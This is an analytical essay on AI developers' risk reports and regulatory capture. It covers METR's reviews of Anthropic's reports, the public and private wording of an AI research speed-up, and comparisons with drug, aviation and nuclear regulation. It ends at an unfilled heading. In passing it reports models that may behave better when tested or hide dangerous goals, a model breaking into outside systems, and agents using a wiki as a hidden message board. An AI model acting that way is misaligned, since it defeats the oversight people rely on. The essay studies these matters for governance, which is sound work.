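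Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this by itself, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records. But an official who understood why the question mattered could have asked the same question.

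An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version had 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR called an issue significant if it added real uncertainty to a claim without affecting the main conclusion. These were the three that remained:

- The model might hide dangerous goals without ever reasoning about them in writing.
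- Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the model recognising its tests and behaving better in them.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data.

Ten of the twelve final issues concerned the reasoning and two concerned missing information. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign that it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a model can be both easy to trick and good at its work.

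METR's checking was limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in it. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

### Agreeing with a conclusion the evidence did not support

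METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and again worried most that the model might recognise when it was being tested. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment (its tests for unintended goals and behaviour) had missed, and suspected that it had missed more. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

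At the time, neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of this model had broken into outside systems in January. METR's statement was still true, because the break-in happened during testing rather than public use. But METR might well have been less reassured if it had known. In its October 2025 review, it had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that a report of finding none would mean more.

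The May 2026 review was the most critical of the first three. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and noted that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

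A small survey can't rule out substantial disagreement among staff, even if everyone surveyed gives the same answer. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say a model can't do something, up to 18% of the staff might still think it can, at the 95% confidence level.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A regulator deciding in February whether to allow the release would not have had that later evidence. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which became the main issue in November.

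Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This counts in the company's favour, since it volunteered bad news about its own models.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of the actual training, and its alignment assessment. It says each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

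Four moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. If each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth of their starting value. But if all four relied on tests that a model could recognise, together they might do little more than halve the odds. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones probably share this weakness to some extent.

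Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They may therefore not agree that the risk is low for a more capable model, even if Anthropic makes the same argument.

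The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the private version. Their review was fairly light and relied on that version alone. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's account of automated research is the clearest case of a public version giving readers a different impression from the private one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

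*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

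In its own review, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.3. A regulator that had only the public text and thought any speed-up between 1.2 and 2 was equally likely would have a best guess of 1.6 and see no chance that the threshold had been crossed.

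Suppose the regulator had been given a central estimate of 1.97 with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.8. This range is invented, but about as wide as one would expect for something so hard to measure. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 47%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The regulator's best guess would have risen by less than a quarter, but its answer to whether the figure exceeded the threshold would have changed from "no" to "quite possibly".

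Someone as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer might have guessed the figure was close to 2, since a company with an estimate of 1.3 would have had good reason to publish it. Most readers probably weren't that suspicious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported only that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

A regulator could not easily have corrected the impression from other public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that public models' scores alone were consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of internal models contradicted that reading. He also lists Anthropic's estimates from later system cards, of at least 1.5 in about late September and then about 1.7. Anyone following the public figures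 would have thought that Anthropic was gradually approaching a level it had privately considered plausible in August.

The words "not yet" also addressed only part of the threshold, which covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A company that thinks it is just below 2, and whose models are improving quickly, has good reason to expect 2 soon. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The amended filing came 118 days after the date the August report applied to.

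In a separate assessment published with its November review, METR estimated the speed-up at a factor of about 2, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the withheld material had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research.

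That is a reasonable defence of withholding training data and research methods, but it does not explain the wording in August. A rival would learn very little about speeding up its research from the words "just below 2". In its earlier report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted commercially sensitive text when publishing that text would not bring a "commensurate public benefit". By that standard, I think it should have published the central estimate and the doubt about whether the figure was already above 2.

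Anthropic deserves credit for writing down its doubts and giving them to an outside organisation that could report on them. If it had written only the public version, nobody outside the company would have learned that the public version differed from the one containing those doubts.

### Errors, framing and weak arguments

The faults in these reports differ in how easily an outsider could have found them.

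| Kind of fault | Example | Could a reader of the public text have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Counting a missing survey answer as a negative one | Probably not |
| Selective framing | Publishing "not yet by a factor of 2" without the central estimate | No |
| Weak inference | Relying on a small staff survey to show that risk was very low | Yes, with some expertise |
| Honest uncertainty | Listing the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Yes, because Anthropic stated it |

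The false statements METR found look like mistakes. Anthropic itself corrected its answer about training pressure, given in a private exchange, after METR asked for details. Weak inferences were much more common than false statements and are easier to deal with, because an expert reader can reject a bad argument without access to the company's files.

A company can be honestly uncertain about its risk estimates, but that uncertainty can disappear when it shortens a private report for the public. In August, Anthropic had honest doubts about its estimate, and leaving them out of the public version made the framing selective. I think this kind of omission is the most serious for a regulator, because readers can get the wrong impression even when every published word is accurate.

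Anthropic made a more serious error of inference when it wrote to Congress about the 2026 break-ins by its models. It said the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes the letter, along with Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but said that its costly safety measures over the past year far outweighed Calvin's criticisms. Those measures may show good intentions, but they would not have helped a member of Congress who had relied on the letter.

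Congress also had trouble getting complete answers. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, it was still asking which models and period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents the review found were the only ones. There was at least one other, the January break-in.

### Why most of the known errors are Anthropic's

Nearly all of these examples come from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean its reports are worse than its rivals'. METR could find the faults because Anthropic gave it access. Suppose one developer makes 10 errors in its reports and gives access to outside reviewers, who find half of them. Another makes 30 and gives no reviewers access, so journalists and users find only a tenth. The public will know of five errors by the first developer and three by the second, so the less accurate developer will look better.

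METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a similar list of assumptions made METR more confident that its tests of GPT-5 were not misleading. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was also reassuring until METR asked for more detail.

OpenAI's most obvious failing was an omission. In September 2026 the public learned that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it. Reviewers who only checked whether OpenAI's published statements were accurate could have missed this.

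Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Their participation is a good sign, but the exercise assessed the companies' risks, not the accuracy of their earlier reports, so it can't show whether Google's or Meta's reports are more accurate than Anthropic's. xAI did not take part, so the exercise provides no evidence about it.

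Outsiders have also checked only selected parts of Anthropic's work. The August report covers risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but none of METR's five reviews deals with the weapons section. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in its article on the August report that the trust had not asked for one.

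A regulator that judged developers by the number of published errors would therefore be harshest on the developer that allowed the most checking, and other developers would learn to keep reviewers out. It would do better to compare errors only between developers that gave reviewers similar access, and to treat the accuracy of a report as unknown if no outsider had checked it.

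## How do company staff and company concepts shape what regulators ask?

METR's staff caught Anthropic's wrong answer about training pressure because they knew enough to ask for details. The questions officials know to ask depend partly on whom they hire, what companies send them and whose terms they use. Regulatory capture researchers have studied each influence, mostly in older industries such as banking, broadcasting and electricity.

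### Jobs, paperwork and outlook

The revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and the companies they regulate, can lead an official to approve a developer's testing plan that leaves out an obvious test. She may hope to work for the developer one day, or she may have worked there and be judging the plan by the company's habits.

She may also have missed the gap because the plan arrived with thousands of pages of other material. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes how excessive information, and the effort needed to process it, can give its senders control over a regulator's decisions, which she calls information capture. American agencies must consider everything they receive when they write rules, and the law gives senders little reason to be brief.

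Suppose the submissions on a proposed rule run to 12,000 pages and one person can read 100 pages a day. A company with ten readers needs 12 working days, an agency with four needs 30, and a campaign group with one needs 120. As campaign groups like this one drop out, the agency hears mostly from the industry. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and nobody is trying to manipulate them.

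An official who has read every page and wants no other job may still miss a gap because the people she respects don't see one. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave a trivia quiz and then labelled some players "stars", in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

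Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the company's main regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A ban on joining the developer would change the official's decision only if she wanted a job there. A shorter file would help only if she was overloaded. If she shares the company's outlook, she may need a colleague with a different background.

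| Influence | What would point to it | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving door | Officials favour their past or future employers | Records of careers and decisions |
| Information capture | Critics drop out as the file grows | Studies of how agencies write rules |
| Cultural capture | Officials with enough time and no job at stake still adopt the industry's view | Experiments on trust and status |

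Real decisions are harder to attribute to one cause because, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, they are "always overdetermined". But the record sometimes makes one explanation less likely. In 2003 an American bank regulator proposed rules that would free national banks from more state laws. It kept the main provision even though it received over 2,700 comment letters and most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. A lack of critics therefore can't explain the decision. A shared outlook could, but so could an honest belief that uniform rules would make credit cheaper, which Kwak accepts was a plausible view.

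### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Dal Bó (2006) surveyed the theory and evidence on capture, emphasizing utilities such as electricity companies. He covered the revolving door and lobbying through information, but his survey predates Wagner's and Kwak's accounts of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, quote his conclusion that evidence on capture's causes and consequences was "scarce". They thought this was still broadly true in 2014, though becoming less so.

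The revolving door is the easiest to study because careers and votes are recorded. William Gormley found in 1979 that decisions in broadcasters' favour became more likely when people moved from broadcasting to the US Federal Communications Commission. Those decisions could reflect a broadcaster's outlook as easily as a broadcaster's interests, so the revolving door can lead to cultural capture. The evidence for cultural capture on its own comes mainly from experiments in which strangers play games, and Kwak doubts that anyone could run similar experiments on regulators.

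Money and lobbying also leave records. Igan and Lambert (*Bank Lobbying*, 2019) reviewed recent studies of banks and found the results consistent with regulatory capture. But *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that few researchers have directly studied the lobbying of agencies as they write rules, when industry expertise matters most.

Moss and Carpenter also warn that people diagnose capture too readily, because almost any decision benefits somebody. In 1927, for example, American radio regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Historians have often blamed the existing stations, which wanted fewer competitors. But listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, and the historical record shows no sign of improper influence.

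Moss and Carpenter describe a model by Nolan McCarty that applies closely to AI. When a subject is complex, regulators pursuing the public interest may still appear to favour the industry because they need its information. This outcome may even be the best available if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation. So a regulator's decision that follows the developer's evidence is weak proof of capture, especially if officials had nothing better to rely on.

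### Moving between government and developers

Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and built the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America and that he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

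The science minister said officials had known since 31 July (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. ARIA was already an Anthropic customer (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*).

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign two days later. The Business and Trade Committee then asked whether ministers would publish their assessments and review the rules on such moves, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford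 as Chair of ARIA* (2026).

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November, that ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic in that time, and that it would report to the department every fortnight. Officials would also look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. McDonald did not answer the question about when recusal would be too weak.

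ARIA is not a regulator, and nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. Recusal could keep him out of particular decisions, but he would still know about the government's thinking on AI. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that taking such knowledge to a company can weaken the state's position later. Moves like this can therefore widen the knowledge gap between developers and government, because a developer learns more about the government that oversees it.

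A report on how California should carry out SB 53 gives a wider view of the people involved. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, name 18 authors and advisers. Notes beside six of the names record a change of employer:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic.
- Dean Ball went to OpenAI.
- Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which takes in developers' reports under SB 53.
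- Two others went to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

Cuéllar is now responsible for Anthropic's policy work and government relationships, according to Anthropic. In January 2026, while still Carnegie's president, he joined the trust that helps govern the company (Anthropic, 2026). Years earlier, he contributed a chapter to the book on preventing regulatory capture that included Kwak's work.

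The report supports giving public bodies the power to verify what developers tell them, so these moves don't show that it favours the companies. They do show how small the field is. If Kwak is right about social networks, people in this group will find one another's arguments more persuasive than a stranger's. But California's agency also got someone from this network who had already worked on its new law.

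Agencies need such people, since much of the skill of testing models comes only with practice. Former company staff can also be sharp critics of their old employers, because they know which questions the company would rather not answer. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024 called "Insiders' Perspectives", former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI researcher William Saunders both criticised how companies were handling the risks. A rule against hiring from industry would keep people like Saunders out of the agencies.

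### How capability thresholds got into law

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and set stricter safeguards for higher levels. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, had helped develop the idea and urged other companies to adopt it. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

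Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies publicly committed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 then called on developers to define "systemic risk tiers" based largely on what models can do. California's SB 53, which became law two months later, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since followed California's approach.

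An idea from a voluntary company policy became part of a legal duty within about two years. The public bodies decided which harms matter, but left much of the rest to the companies.

| Decision | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | The state defines catastrophic risk | The Code names four main risks, and developers look for others |
| What level of ability is a warning sign? | The developer decides | The developer decides and gives reasons |
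| How much testing is enough? | The developer decides | The Code sets general standards, and the developer applies them |
| How much risk is acceptable? | The developer decides | The developer decides and gives reasons |

A company's concepts can shape what people ask, as they did in the dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe a roughly twofold speed-up because Anthropic's own policy set the threshold there. A regulator that joined the argument would have been accepting two as the right threshold, when it could also have asked why it wasn't 1.5.

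Borrowing the companies' terms still has advantages. Officials can compare several developers' thresholds for biological weapons and ask why one is looser than the others. That would be hard if every company described its risks in its own way, or if a regulator invented terms that didn't fit anyone's tests. It also matters that a nonprofit helped to develop this concept, even though companies spread it.

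### Value choices that look like methods

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that many of the judgements companies make about what counts as safe, or as enough testing, look like technical details to readers. The Code sets the stages at which developers must disclose information, but developers decide much of what is relevant and how to describe it.

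One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so testers can't tell whether it could have done the tasks it refuses in a test of its abilities. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. OpenAI's method gives a score of 70%, while counting refusals as failures gives 30% and leaving them out gives 50%. If the threshold were 60%, the model would cross it only under OpenAI's method.

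OpenAI's choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. But it is also a judgment about which mistake is worse, and nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical detail.

The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment. Martino Lena argues that better science alone can't settle whether that was acceptable. Her remaining example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, days before Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators on its premises. The companies may have made both decisions in good faith, she writes, but regulators should not have to rely on their good faith.

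All three examples come from public documents, so the choices are unlabelled more than hidden. Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise. Developers would state what they chose at each point and why. The Office would not dictate the choices, but it could see which developers were outliers.

This would probably help most with choices like the treatment of refusals, where officials could compare methods even if the stated reasons were vague. It would help less with decisions like releasing a model that is harder to monitor, because officials would know the company had made a judgement but would still need their own view of how much risk to accept.

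### What research on AI lobbying has found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies tried to bring them about.

| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
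| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts interviewed mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The prominence of agenda-setting suggests that companies' main influence may be over which questions come up at all. But the 17 interviews show only what informed people believe about that influence, not how much it changed any law.

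*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) coded the statements made at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, looking for common assumptions, especially those that follow the industry's framing. This method can find ideas that nobody would mention in an interview because everyone takes them for granted. It can't easily show where the ideas came from, since a senator and a chief executive may both have picked up the same one from a newspaper.

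Lobbying documents are good evidence of what a company wanted. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites an OpenAI white paper as an example of capture. In it, OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk AI narrowly. On its own, the white paper shows only an attempt. The outcome was mixed. The final AI Act did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, but it gave their developers separate duties.

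### Which safeguards work?

Some of the best evidence concerns cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining or lobbying for companies too soon after leaving government. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses differences in when American states adopted such laws to estimate their effect on electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. If the laws reduced capture, the officials who regulate utilities should have allowed smaller price rises. Prices for industrial customers grew more slowly for about three years, then returned to their earlier trend. Prices for homes and shops showed no effect.

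Utility commissioners in states that had the laws were less likely to move to the private sector, but they also served shorter terms. Shorter terms could be a serious drawback for an AI regulator that needs experienced testers. But electricity prices have to cover costs eventually, so the study might miss benefits that such laws would have in a field where officials have more discretion.

Isolating officials from companies could also reduce how much regulators learn. In the mathematical model in Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, a company provides more information when it has some hope of winning the regulator over.

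The evidence for recusal is weaker. Clifford's arrangement lasted five days after it became public. This shows that it failed to reassure Parliament, but it doesn't show whether it would have protected ARIA's decisions. Recusal suits a conflict over a particular contract but does little about a shared outlook, which affects decisions that nobody would think to list as conflicts.

Moss and Carpenter's safeguards against that problem include independent experts from varied backgrounds and "devil's advocates" inside agencies, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. They describe research on preventing capture as still at an early stage. In AI, the UK AI Security Institute is already a good example of a rival source of concepts. By showing how strongly token budgets affect hacking scores, it gave every regulator a new question to ask about a developer's test.

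Outsiders who work inside a company may gradually lose their independence. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier labs. These teams would be in much the same position as the bank supervisor who said "I'm one of you". Rotating the teams regularly might reduce the risk, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further, treating capture by large technology companies as one reason to rely on general law instead of new AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, makes a related case against a central AI regulator and points out that capture need not involve corruption.

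Moss and Carpenter answer this kind of argument by separating weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a regulation brings benefits worth 100 and costs 40, for a net gain of 60. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 30, capture is weak. The regulation is still worth having, and the sensible response is to reduce the influence. Capture is strong if the loss exceeds 60, because the public would then be better off with no regulation. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but they were writing about established agencies. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has good figures for its benefits or for how much the companies' influence has reduced them.

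## How do regulators in other industries handle the same problem?

SB 53 may be too new to judge, but regulators of medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors, banks and cars have depended on companies' knowledge for decades. In the United States, companies produce most of the safety evidence in all five industries. The industries differ in who can see the raw data, who can check it independently and the consequences of a false report.

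| Industry | Who produces the evidence | Who else sees the raw data | Who can check it independently | What a false report can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company, in trials on patients | The regulator, patient by patient | The regulator's statisticians and inspectors | No approval, fines, prosecution |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer | The regulator, for the parts it keeps to itself | The regulator's engineers, if they know what to ask | Small fines before a crash, much more after one |
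| Reactors | The plant's operator | Inspectors who work at the plant | The same inspectors | Fines, prosecution, a shutdown |
| Banks | The bank | Supervisors, in confidence | Supervisors, and investors for published accounts | Fines, limits on business |
| Cars (emissions) | The manufacturer, in a laboratory | Regulators see results, but rarely the software | Anyone with a car and measuring equipment | Billions of dollars, in Volkswagen's case |

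### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug runs and pays for the trials itself. But before it first gives the drug to people, it has to send its plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Since 2007 it has also had to enter most trials beyond the earliest stage in a public register. The FDA knows that a trial exists before anybody knows the result, so a company with bad results can't pretend to have no results, as it could in Dye's model.

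When a drug company applies for approval, it gives the FDA the data on each patient in its trials. FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis or look into a side effect that the company played down. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that took part and compare the company's data with patients' records.

A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues looked at 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and never published the remaining 22. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. Both the doctor and the FDA were relying on trials that companies had run, but the FDA got a better answer because it had the full list.

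The FDA still has to take much of what happens in the hospitals on trust. A 2007 report by the US health department's inspector general estimated that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites in the early 2000s. Heavy penalties partly make up for the lack of inspections. The drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and paid $500 million.

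### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify new American airliners, and for more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked for a model that had two crashes in five months, killing 346 people. A unit of Boeing engineers, still on the company's payroll, acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016.

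The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

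| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told it |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, "speed trim" | It gives MCAS no special attention |
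| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 | An official agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits its safety analyses | It hands Boeing the final approval of both main analyses |
| March 2017 | Boeing gets its certificate | It certifies the aircraft |

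FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second test, but none reported it, and no rule required them to. One of these engineers also agreed to the plan to call MCAS an addition to speed trim. According to the minutes, the reason was that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training, a discount that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. By comparison, Boeing had just settled a series of other FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms.

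Boeing replies that it told the FAA about MCAS by name many times, described it as new, and mentioned its wider operating range, which FAA staff saw in test flights. This is at least partly true. AINonline (2020), citing a timeline by the transportation department's inspector general, reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but that key certification engineers said they did not. An international team of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Information was fragmented in much the same way at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

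The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blame regulatory capture. They have good evidence that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts in other cases, such as lightning protection on the 787. But for MCAS, the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information explains more, because the certification engineers never had the facts that might have led them to object. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that the FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing could provide the documents the process required without disclosing the test result most likely to change an engineer's mind.

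The FAA also had few people to notice what was missing. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA could also have noticed, but 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they had felt "undue pressure". The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

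Boeing has since paid more, including $29 million in damages that a Chicago jury awarded to the family of a 737 MAX victim (BSS, *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*, 2026). The company also accepted full responsibility for the second crash in open court (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). But a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request, although he disagreed with it (Wicho, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, 2025). A penalty that comes seven years later also does little to deter an engineer who has to meet a deadline this month.

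Delegation does not always fail. American airlines had one passenger death on roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers' staff were doing most of the certification work. Delegation seems to have worked well for familiar parts and badly for a new one that the company had described as familiar.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They have offices there, read the plant's logs and can go almost anywhere without giving notice. Because they regularly walk around the plant, an operator would find it hard to hide a broken pump from them.

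Operators can more easily hide problems in places that inspectors don't routinely see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the site. It was under insulation, in a place that people normally examine only when the reactor is off, and the operator had misled the NRC about its earlier inspections to postpone a shutdown. The operator paid $28 million in 2006 to settle the criminal case. The inspectors had the access they needed, but the NRC still relied on the operator to tell it what condition the vessel was in.

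### Silicon Valley Bank

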